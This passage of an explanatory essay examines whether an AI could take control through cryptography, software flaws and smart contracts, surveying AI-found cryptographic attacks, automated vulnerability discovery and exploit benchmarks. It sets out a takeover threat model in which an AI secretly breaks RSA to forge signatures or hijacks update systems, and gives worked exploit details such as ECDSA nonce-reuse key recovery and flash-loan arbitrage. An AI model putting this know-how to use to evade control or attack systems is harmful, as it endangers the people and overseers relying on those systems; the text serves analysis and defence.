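But better mathematics sometimes makes an attack practical immediately. SIKE was a public-key system that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. Cryptographers had studied the idea behind it for about eleven years. In July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru recovered a key for its smallest proposed size in about an hour on a single processor core.

The secret in SIKE was a path between elliptic curves, and finding such a path still seems to be hard in general. But users also had to publish how the secret path moved certain points, so that both sides could arrive at the same key. Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to find the path from this extra information. They didn't need a faster computer, and the energy needed to search all the keys was irrelevant because their attack avoided that search.

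Researchers have broken hash functions in a similar way. In 2004, Xiaoyun Wang's group showed how to find two inputs with the same MD5 hash, which was then in wide use. Flame, spyware discovered in 2012, used a forged certificate based on such a collision to pass itself off as a Microsoft update. An agent that could forge signatures on updates would have a direct way to install its code on other people's machines.

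### What AI has found so far

AI systems began producing results of this kind in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review in another NIST competition. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a hidden symmetry in the scheme's lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, this reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* reports that the attack then recovered a key in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

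HAWK-256 was a small version set as a challenge for codebreakers, and the larger sizes proposed for actual use remain impractical to attack. Nobody had deployed the scheme. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to restore its security, which removes much of its appeal.

The second result concerned AES-128, which has 10 rounds. The model made the best attack on a 7-round version 200 to 800 times faster, which is equivalent to shortening the key by about 8 to 10 bits. The attack doesn't work on the full cipher. Even on 7 rounds, it still takes around 2^89 operations, and the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choosing, or about 6 × 10^32 bytes.

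A third result shows how suddenly attacks can improve. The best published attack on 13 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Anthropic reports a new one that needs fewer than 2^30 and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher has 24 rounds, so it is also unbroken, but the improvement shows that the strength of the best known attack depends on who has looked for one.

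The model's skill was uneven. At first it didn't attempt AES, answering that no improvement was possible, and a researcher had to prompt it repeatedly to look for something new. Two researchers then spent nearly a month checking the AES result. They could check the LEA attack simply by choosing random keys and seeing whether the attack recovered them, since they had an exact copy of the cipher.

The cryptographer Matthew Green argues in Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that HAWK is the more important case, because the attack used only well-known tools, applied more thoroughly than anyone had bothered to before. He expects AI to make less progress against ciphers such as AES, which were deliberately designed to be hard to untangle. A public-key system needs a tidy mathematical structure with a hidden way for the private key's owner to reverse the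 computation. People have found only a handful of these structures and studied them less than one might hope. If he is right, extra intelligence will threaten public-key systems long before it threatens AES.

In November the work reached widely used systems. NIST's main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both depend on lattices with extra algebraic structure, which saves time and space. Anthropic's unreleased models found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of independent cryptographers, gives its running time as n^O(log n), where n measures the size of each structured piece and the number of pieces stays fixed. For very large n, this grows much more slowly than an exponential.

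In practice n is only 256, and at that size the constants hidden in the formula matter more than its form. With an illustrative constant of 16, the time would be n^(16 log₂ n). For n = 256, log₂ n is 8, so the attack would take 256^128 = 2^1024 steps. According to the assessment, even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need far fewer steps and are still infeasible.

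The group expects somebody to improve the new algorithm soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever matter at the sizes used in practice. Anthropic still ranks the two standards among the strongest public-key systems, but said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (quoted in Anews, *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption*, 2026). The models found no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, which is mildly encouraging but doesn't prove that none exists.

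Nobody can test such an algorithm by running it, as Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits pointed out in The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*. Experts have to find the mistakes on paper. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes a more dramatic claim from earlier in the year. Three researchers refuted it by proving that the algorithm couldn't solve the problem it was meant for.

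### Has AI weakened a standard cipher?

As of early December 2026, nobody has published a practical AI-discovered attack on full AES, SHA-256, RSA, elliptic curves, ML-KEM or ML-DSA at the sizes people use, though unpublished attacks may exist. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Altcoinlog's *NSA post-quantum alert hits bitcoin, with no sign its keys are broken* (2026) quotes the agency's reason, which was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency didn't name the systems or explain the discoveries.

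A calmer joint statement the same day, which the NSA also signed, said that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. But Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on something "a big deal" and couldn't yet give details. The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026) reports that he advised people to assume RSA and elliptic curves could be vulnerable. Nobody has produced any evidence for a rumour that AI had cracked RSA with 2,048-bit keys.

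The NSA wouldn't urge people to adopt the new standards quickly if it thought somebody had just broken them, so any serious discovery more probably concerns the older systems. This is only an inference, and the lattice result could explain some of the wording of the NSA's advice. But it would be wrong to say either that cryptography has been unaffected in 2026 or that AI has broken it.

For a takeover, secrecy would matter as much as the discovery. If everyone learns that a system is weak, they can replace it, though this takes years and doesn't protect messages already copied. An AI that broke RSA and told nobody could read traffic and forge signatures before it was replaced. Even then, people who already shared a key could keep using AES, and SLH-DSA, a third NIST standard, makes signatures from hash functions alone. In the worst case, strangers would have to exchange keys in person, which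 would be extremely inconvenient but wouldn't give the attacker control of every computer.

### Going around the cipher

An intelligent attacker would probably start by looking for weaknesses outside the cipher. In 1993 the Cambridge researcher Ross Anderson studied how criminals had defeated the security of cash machines. He found that nearly all the breaches came from bad implementation and bad management, and almost none from codebreaking. The same is true of most security failures since.

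Keys have to be random. From 2006 to 2008, a mistaken edit to the cryptographic software in Debian, a version of Linux, removed almost all the randomness from the keys it generated. Even a 2,048-bit key had only 15 bits of randomness, so for a given type of machine and key there were just 32,768 possibilities, which an attacker could list in advance.

Sony's mistake with the PlayStation 3 was even simpler. In the elliptic-curve signatures it used, the signer picks a new secret number k each time and publishes two values, r, which depends on k, and

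s = (h + r·d) / k

where h is the hash of the message and d is the private key. (The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed prime.) Sony used the same k every time. Subtracting one signature from another removes d, which leaves k = (h₁ − h₂)/(s₁ − s₂), and putting k back into the first equation gives d = (s₁k − h₁)/r. In 2010 a group of hackers announced that they could recover Sony's private key with this school algebra. The hard problem underneath was as hard as ever.

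A flaw in a cryptographic library, the shared code that programmers use instead of writing their own, exposes every program that relies on it. Heartbleed, a missing length check in the OpenSSL library, let anyone on the internet read fragments of a server's memory until 2014, sometimes including its private keys. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview found implementation errors in several major libraries before it found anything wrong with the mathematics. One would expect this order, because a programmer can make a mistake on any line and an attacker with a copy of the code can test each suspicion in seconds.

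Messages also have to be readable at both ends, where people handle them. In March 2025 senior American officials used Signal, a messaging app with strong encryption, to discuss plans for air strikes on Yemen. One of them had added a journalist to the group by mistake, so he received the messages even though the app had encrypted them correctly.

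## Software flaws: finding and testing them on exact copies

Heartbleed exposed secret keys because a programmer left out one check, and mistakes like that exist in every large program. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do something its owner did not permit, and an exploit is an input or program that uses one. Finding a serious vulnerability in well-tested software used to take an expert days or weeks, but in 2026 AI systems began finding thousands of them.

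### Why the work suits a machine

A failed attack on a private copy of a web browser uses only computing time. An input that crashes the browser once will usually crash it again, so the searcher can trace the cause. The main exceptions are race conditions, which depend on timing. A checking tool can also report when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, so nobody has to judge whether such a flaw is real.

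Programmers automated part of this search decades ago with fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and waits for a crash. Fuzzing finds many flaws, but it is poor at finding those that only a very unusual input triggers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that fuzzers had missed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a video library. FFmpeg numbered the pieces of each video frame and used 65,535 to mean "no piece here", so it failed only if a frame had so many pieces that a real one got that number. Ordinary frames have a handful of pieces, so random changes to a video will almost never produce such a frame, but somebody who reads the code carefully can see the problem.

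A language model can look for flaws by reading the code. Carlini's team at Anthropic put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked Claude Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, guessed what might be wrong, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated this until they demonstrated a flaw or gave up. Another copy reviewed each report and discarded trivial ones. When the source code was secret, the model could reconstruct an approximation of it from the program as sold and test its guesses on that program.

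A thousand of these runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000. They produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone on the network crash the machine. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

The method works best for memory errors, because the checking tool recognises them reliably. An earlier Claude model reported 112 such flaws in the Firefox browser, and all were real. A login page that lets in the wrong person doesn't crash, so recognising the flaw requires knowing what the page was supposed to do. Carlini and colleagues report that the model is good at finding such flaws too, but they can't confirm them automatically.

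### From one flaw to thousands

Google's Big Sleep, a project of its Project Zero security team and DeepMind, gave a language model tools for browsing code, running test programs and using a debugger. In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones. The researchers had shown the model recent changes to the code and asked it to look for flaws similar to one already fixed. SQLite's developers fixed the new flaw the day it was reported, before any official release contained it. The researchers then tried to find the flaw by fuzzing and failed after 150 hours of processor time.

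In July 2025 Google said that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which only attackers knew about and which they were preparing to use. The developers' fix confirms that the flaw was real, but Google is the only source for what the attackers were planning. In August Google listed 20 more flaws in open-source software.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a more controlled test, the AI Cyber Challenge. *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the contest, describes how teams built fully autonomous systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in C and Java projects. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in 54 million lines of code. They knew where these flaws were, so they could score the results without relying on the teams' claims.

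The seven finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the number planted as 70, so the systems found 77%. *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped run the contest, gives it as 63, or 86% found. By that second count, the systems had found 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, according to DARPA. Computing for the final cost $359,000, including $82,000 for language models, or about $152 per successful task.

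A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that has survived years of use, so the 18 flaws that nobody had planted are better evidence. The systems produced patches for 11 of them. DARPA then offered prize money for work on important open-source software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026.

The numbers became much larger in April, when Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. It gave selected companies and developers early access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could repair their software. Because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and describing them would have helped attackers, Anthropic published hashes of some of its reports instead. When it releases a report, anyone can compute its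 hash and compare it with the published one to confirm that the text hasn't changed.

### How many of the flaws are real?

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate software flaws, according to the company's public count (Anthropic, 2026). Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, including 3,225 that no outside firm had checked, and the maintainers had patched 629. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) repeats the figures for May, when 1,596 had been reported and 97 patched. Since then, the patched share has risen from 6% to 12%, while the number reported but still unpatched has grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

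Anthropic engaged the outside firms itself, and maintainers have been harder to convince. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers have a reason to play down flaws in their own work, but they also know best which parts of the code an outsider can reach.

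Five early findings in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, turned out to be one vulnerability, one harmless bug and three false alarms. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, curl's maintainer decided that 19 of 34 later reports were not vulnerabilities and that six were of low severity. These results come from a single, unusually well-tested project.

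VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, found 442 entries in the public vulnerability catalogue that it could trace to Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts this at about 0.5% of the year's entries and says attackers are known to have used two of them. It also says that Anthropic's detailed ledger marks only 217 findings as fixed, while its dashboard shows 629. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do and criticises Anthropic for asking people to trust figures they can't check.

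The fixes show that the models find many real vulnerabilities. But nobody outside Anthropic has reviewed most of the 37,966 findings, so that total is a poor guide to how many serious vulnerabilities there are.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

A flaw that crashes a program may be useless for taking control of it. Until 2026, AI was much worse at turning flaws into working exploits than at finding them. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. It produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. These exploits attacked the engine running on its own, without the browser's other defences.

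That was Anthropic's own test, but an outside benchmark gave a similar result. ExploitBench, built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. For each flaw, a model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it. A program scores the exploit, running it on several memory layouts so that a lucky guess doesn't count. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos took complete control of V8 in the standard set-up, which it did for 21 of the 41 flaws. Anthropic ran its models itself, and Lee and Brumley verified the results.

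In each of the 898 tasks in a larger benchmark, ExploitGym, Mythos had a known flaw to exploit and a vulnerable copy of the software to practise on. It exploited the intended flaw in only 157 tasks, with a two-hour limit and some protections switched off.

One of the V8 exploits worked almost every time, while publicly known exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. Reliability matters to an attacker who may get only one attempt at the real target, and the attacker can achieve it by testing on a private copy.

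Other results have gone out of date quickly. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos had found flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that an attacker could trigger over a network, but that it could not exploit any of them after several thousand scans. Linux has several layers of defence, and the model got past them only when it already had an ordinary user's access. By early November, Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) had described a different network flaw. Anthropic says a Claude model wrote an exploit for it that takes full control of certain Linux servers. The flaw is a race condition, and losing the race does no damage, so an attacker can keep trying. Hackaday had seen no large-scale attacks using it.

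Hackaday also describes a ten-day run by OpenAI in October. An unreleased model found 2,300 suspected flaws in the Linux kernel and reproduced 1,700 of them. From these it produced 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user administrator control of a standard desktop version. An attacker would need some access to the machine before using any of them. The run cost about $1.2 million. These figures all come from OpenAI.

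### 8.5 million identical crashes

An exploit that works on the attacker's copy may also work on millions of others. An accident in July 2024 showed how far one fault can spread through identical software. The security company CrowdStrike sent a small data file to Windows computers that ran its protective software. The file required 21 values, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the 21st, it read memory outside the list and crashed. Because the software ran inside the Windows kernel, Windows crashed too, and many machines crashed again at every restart.

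CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Many computers crashed before they could receive a correction, so technicians had to go to each one and delete the file by hand.

The crash was predictable, and loading the file on one ordinary Windows computer before release would have revealed it. CrowdStrike had instead relied on an automatic check that itself contained a mistake. It now sends such files out in stages. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected because they never received the file. An attacker in control of a similar update system could disable a great many computers at once, although everyone would notice within minutes. The variety of software in use and people who could repair machines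 in person would limit the damage.

### Making copies differ on purpose

Many operating systems randomize a program's memory layout, which gives each copy some hidden state. Many exploits must direct the program to a particular address. If the attacker doesn't know n bits of that address, and those bits are truly random, a guess succeeds with probability 2^−n, which is one in 65,536 for 16 bits and about one in 268 million for 28 bits. Greater intelligence doesn't improve these odds, just as it doesn't help an attacker guess the key of a one-time pad.

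It can guess more often. If the system chooses a new layout after each failure, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − 2^−n)^k

If the layout stays the same between attempts, each failure rules out one possibility, and a search over n unknown bits takes about 2^(n−1) attempts on average. In 2004 Hovav Shacham and colleagues tested this against a web server with 16 unknown bits, which was typical for Linux on the processors of the time. They got in after 216 seconds on average. Ordinary programs on modern systems have more unknown bits, and a wrong guess usually crashes the target, which may alert its owner.

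A leak removes the protection. The system moves large blocks of code as a unit, so an attacker who learns one address can calculate the others in the block, and the chance of success rises from 2^−n to nearly 1. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos combined two, three or four Linux flaws into one exploit. In the case they outline, the first flaw revealed the layout and the others used it. They expect defences that only make an attack tedious to weaken, because a model can do tedious work quickly. They still class randomisation as a hard barrier, but their own examples show that it is one only while the layout stays secret.

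Accidental differences between machines can also hinder an attacker. In October 2026 attackers began using a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. PHP's memory layout depends on the version, the extensions and the application, so an exploit built for one server rarely worked on another. Hacktron's *October’s Critical CVEs, Two Weeks On* reports that leading AI models adapted the exploit to a new target in hours, while the freely downloadable models it tried could not. Hacktron builds AI tools for finding flaws, so it has an interest in this result. The report also describes an attack through Brotli, a data-compression library. When another company replayed that attack in a laboratory, the last stage failed in all 50 attempts.

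### Proving that a program is correct

Randomisation makes a flaw harder to use, whereas formal verification aims to show that there are none of certain kinds. Programmers write a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program may do, and then prove that the program never does anything else. In symbols,

behaviours of the program ⊆ behaviours the specification allows

Rice's theorem rules out a method that does this for every program, but people can still write one program with a proof in mind.

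The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that keeps the programs running on it separate. Gerwin Klein and colleagues described its proof in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and a computer checked the proof, which had about 200,000 lines. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and working through the proof revealed another 144. The proof covers every possible input, so it rules out whole classes of flaws, including the memory errors that AI systems readily find in other software.

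A superintelligence couldn't find an input that breaks a correct theorem, so it would have to examine the theorem's assumptions. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler (the program that turns C into machine code) made no mistakes, that the hardware worked as described, and that the start-up code and about 600 lines of hand-written machine instructions were correct. Later work checked the compiled program directly, which removed the need to trust the compiler but not the hardware. Rowhammer flips bits that the proof assumes won't change, and Spectre reads secrets through timing, which the specification leaves out. The specification may also permit something its writers would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

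The proof doesn't cover the programs that run on the kernel either, but the kernel can contain the damage when one of them fails. DARPA tested this with an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Professional attackers started with full control of one part of its computer system, which ran ordinary Linux, and could not get from there into the flight controls.

Proofs take so much work that most software will not have one soon. Memory-safe languages take less work and automatically prevent most memory errors, except in sections the programmer marks as exempt. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos found a flaw in such a section of a program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not turn it into an exploit that took control.

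### Who gains from faster searching?

The same search can help attackers exploit flaws and developers repair them. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that as both sides invest more in finding software flaws, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later.

A simple version of the argument supposes that a program has N flaws and that each side finds any particular flaw with probability p, independently of the other. Defenders repair what they find at once. The attacker is then left, on average, with

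N × p × (1 − p)

usable flaws. For N = 100, that is 9 flaws when p is 0.1, 25 when p is 0.5, and 9 again when p is 0.9. As p approaches 1 the number falls to zero, because the defender has found nearly everything.

An attacker may need only one flaw, though, so the defender has to remove nearly all of them. With p at 0.99, the attacker has one flaw left on average and a 63% chance of having at least one. That chance drops to about 10% only when p reaches 0.999. New code also keeps adding flaws. In the defender's favour, developers can search their code before anyone else sees it, and if both sides use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws.

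Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, relies on the later part of this curve in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a superhuman AI wipes out humanity. Buterin objects that the scenario lets the AI's powers of attack grow enormously while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He expects software defenders to do well in the end because they can also use AI to find and remove flaws. His reply depends on defenders having AI nearly as good as the attacker's. If the attacker's system were far ahead and kept its discoveries to itself, p would be much higher for one side than for the other.

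Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can favour defenders. They argue that defenders have long used automated tools to find flaws before attackers do, and that AI continues this practice. Carlini and colleagues agree about the long run but expect a difficult transition. They cite fuzzing, which some people feared would mainly help attackers but which became a standard part of protecting software.

All these arguments depend on defenders repairing the flaws they find, and repair is much slower than discovery. A maintainer has to confirm the flaw, write a patch and release it, and then users have to install it. The usual convention, as Anthropic explains it, is to keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. But the patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a list of 100 Linux flaws that were already public. It chose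 40 as promising, and more than half of its attempts to exploit these succeeded. One of the harder exploits took under a day and cost less than $2,000.

More searching by defenders can harm machines that never install updates, because attackers learn from each published patch about another flaw that still works on them. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports that about one in five Android devices browsing the web in India runs a version for which Google no longer provides critical system fixes. Even maintained systems can be updated too late. An AI system found a flaw in BeyondTrust, software for remote access to company computers, and Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that attackers were using it within four days of its disclosure.

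So far, attacks have grown far less than discoveries. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the public catalogue had added more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025. NDTV reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had confirmed attacks using 283 flaws so far that year, compared with 245 in all of 2025. Google's researchers found that attackers had used about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's summary of their study. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the researchers regard attacks on AI-found flaws as an early sign rather than an established trend. Evidence of an attack can take months to appear, so the attack counts will rise, but they don't yet show attackers overwhelming defenders.

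Defenders can also patch too fast. In November, failures hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator within about a week. The causes are still unclear, but experts quoted in CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026) suspect emergency patches that companies installed within hours without full testing. Doing so would repeat CrowdStrike's mistake under greater pressure. A company can avoid this mistake by first testing each patch on an exact copy of its systems, but many companies don't have one, and attackers can start studying a patch as soon as it is public.

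## Smart contracts: attacks that can be simulated exactly in advance

Anyone can make an exact copy of a public blockchain. A blockchain is a list of transactions, grouped into blocks, that thousands of computers called nodes store and extend. Each block contains the hash of the one before it, so altering an old block requires changing all the later ones. Bitcoin's blockchain mainly records payments. Ethereum's also stores smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and pay it out as their code directs. A contract can run an exchange or make loans without employees. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) puts the value held in open-source contracts at more than $100 billion.

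Each Ethereum node works out the balances itself by running every transaction, because no bank keeps an official record. If two nodes got different results, they would disagree about who owned what, so Ethereum's designers removed the usual causes of variation. Transactions run one at a time, in the order in which the block lists them. The arithmetic uses whole numbers, which avoids rounding differences. A contract can read only data that every node shares, so it can't look at a web page or its node's clock. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, note that nodes get the same result if they start from the same state and run the same sequence of transactions.

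An endless loop in a contract would hang every node. No program can detect every such loop in advance (this is the halting problem), so Ethereum charges for each step of computation. The sender sets a maximum number of steps, and the transaction stops if it reaches that maximum.

### Trying the attack in private

Anyone can start a private copy of the chain on a laptop, with the real contracts and balances, and run a transaction there. If nothing relevant changes before the transaction runs on the real chain, it will have exactly the same effect.

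The sender can also add a condition, such as "cancel everything unless I end up with more money than I started with". If the condition fails, the nodes reverse every step, and the sender loses only the fee for the computation. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that buys a token for 2 ether (Ethereum's currency) and sells it for 3 in a single transaction. Either both trades happen or neither does, whereas in an ordinary market the purchase might go through and the sale fail.

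To see how an attacker can plan such a trade exactly, imagine an exchange contract that holds 100 ether and 120 tokens. It sets its price by a common rule, which keeps the product of the two holdings constant, in this case at 12,000. Another contract, the Shop, buys tokens for 1.2 ether each, a price its owner set months ago and forgot. A trader who pays x ether into the exchange receives 120x/(100 + x) tokens. After selling them to the Shop, and ignoring fees, the trader has made

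profit = 144x/(100 + x) − x

The trader earns the most by paying in 20 ether. The exchange then holds 120 ether and 100 tokens, and the trader sells the 20 tokens to the Shop for 24 ether, a profit of 4. The exchange's price has now risen to 1.2 ether, the same as the Shop's, so buying more tokens would add no profit. Paying in 10 ether earns about 3.09, and paying in 30 earns about 3.23.

The trader can borrow the 20 ether through a flash loan, which lasts for a single transaction. If the trader doesn't repay it by the end, the whole transaction is reversed, including the loan. Attackers often use such loans to distort a price that another contract relies on.

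### What AI agents have taken in simulation

In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, developed in a project with Anthropic. It contains 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent receives a contract's source code, a private copy of the blockchain and a million units of simulated currency. It has an hour to find a flaw and write an exploit that earns at least 0.1 units. With up to eight attempts per contract, ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

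Some of that success could come from memory, because people had published explanations of many of these attacks before the models were trained. On attacks that happened after their training data ended, the three best models together still succeeded in 19 cases, or 56%, so the ability carries over to attacks they hadn't read about. Those 19 attacks were worth up to $4.6 million, although two contracts accounted for 92% of that. But every contract in the benchmark had a flaw that somebody had already exploited, and a thief choosing targets wouldn't know which contracts had one.

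Xiao and colleagues therefore also tested the agents on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. In one contract, a function that should only have estimated a user's reward also credited it, so anyone could create tokens by calling it repeatedly. GPT-5's runs cost $1.22 each on average and $3,476 in total, which left a profit of about $109 per flaw. Both flaws were real. An anonymous helper rescued the money from one contract, and an attacker took about $1,000 from the other contract four days after the agents found its flaw.

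With two successes in 2,849 contracts, a thief in late 2025 would have spent most of the budget on contracts that yielded nothing. This doesn't imply a failure rate of 99.9%, because nobody knows how many of the contracts were exploitable.

The models have improved since then. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues updated the benchmark with 12 attacks reported after 1 January that year. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, again with up to eight attempts each, and took $35 million in simulation.

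EVMbench, which OpenAI released with the crypto investment firm Paradigm in February 2026, tests AI agents on 117 smart-contract flaws, mostly from public code-review competitions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at draining funds, while GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3%. The agents attack contracts on an otherwise empty chain, and the test leaves out anything that depends on precise timing. OpenZeppelin (2026), which audits contracts, says at least four of the flaws labelled high severity can't be exploited in practice.

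Peng and colleagues got a very different result when they tested five agents on 22 real attacks, all of which took place after the models had been released. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 13 of the 20 flaws they could grade it on, but none of the agents produced a profitable exploit in 110 attempts, with six hours allowed for each.

The zero is hard to reconcile with *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 541 real attacks and used 200 of them to test exploitation. Each agent's score was the share of the original attacker's profit that it took. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.7%, at $2.39 per case, and Opus 4.6, which had failed every time for Peng's group, averaged 37.4%. Huang's group told the agents which function was faulty and what kind of flaw it had, which probably explains much of the difference. Such a hint can't explain the SCONE-bench results, because those agents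 didn't get one, but they did have up to eight attempts and plenty of starting money. A real attacker gets no hint but can try as often as it likes, so Peng's zero probably understates the danger.

Huang and colleagues also found that Opus 4.7's exploitation score fell from 44.9% on older attacks to 38.8% on those from 2025 onwards. They treat the later attacks as new to every model. But Cheng and colleagues give January 2026 as the latest training cut-off among Anthropic's models, so Opus 4.7 may have been trained on accounts of some of these attacks. If so, the drop on attacks that were new to it could be larger.

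The agents were worse at repairs. GPT-5.5 wrote a patch that stopped the attack and preserved normal use in 23.4% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9% of attacks, but nearly always by also breaking the contract for legitimate users. Only 153 of the 541 cases involved a contract whose owner could replace the code after release. In the other cases, the developers had to find the flaw before release, when they could have run the same simulations as an attacker.

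### Somebody else may go first

A simulation gives the exact effect of a transaction on one state, but other people can change that state before the transaction runs. Transactions normally wait in public view until somebody includes them in a block. A rival can see one waiting and get its own transaction executed first, which is called front-running.

Suppose a rival makes the 20-ether trade from the example before the original trader does. The exchange now holds 120 ether and 100 tokens, so the original trader's 20 ether buys only 14.29 tokens. The Shop pays 17.14 ether for them, and the trader loses 2.86 ether instead of gaining 4. With the condition attached, the transaction reverses itself and the trader loses only the fee. A rival's bot can also simulate each waiting transaction on its own copy of the chain and, when one makes money, submit the same trade with its own address as the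 recipient.

Daian and colleagues recorded such a contest in November 2018. Someone had offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably by mistake, and two bots competed to sell to them. Each bot kept resubmitting its transaction with a higher fee so that whoever built the next block would put it first. They sent 85 bids in less than 14 seconds, but the contest was over after five, by which time the price offered per step of computation had risen more than fivefold. The winner took about $267 and paid a fee of $5.13. The loser paid roughly $1.50 for its failed transaction.

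Because failure is so cheap, an agent doesn't need to predict who will go first. If it has a probability q of being first, gains G if it is and pays a fee f if it isn't, then an attempt is worth making when

qG > (1 − q)f

With a gain of 4 ether and a fee of 0.005, q need only exceed about one in 800. But competition reduces G, because rivals can bid up the fee until it takes most of the winner's profit.

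Whoever builds a block decides the order of its transactions. Miners did this until 2022, when Ethereum replaced them with validators, who put up ether as a deposit. Builders can put their own trades first, or place one on each side of a customer's purchase to profit from the rise in price. Daian and colleagues warned that miners might rebuild past blocks to capture profits that others had already taken. *A2MM* (2021) estimates that a miner with 10% of Ethereum's computing power would try to replace a block if the opportunity was worth more than four times the normal block reward. A trader can hide a transaction from the bots by sending it privately to a builder, but then has to trust the builder. The transactions other people will send in the next few seconds are hidden state, which no copy of the chain contains.

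### The DAO

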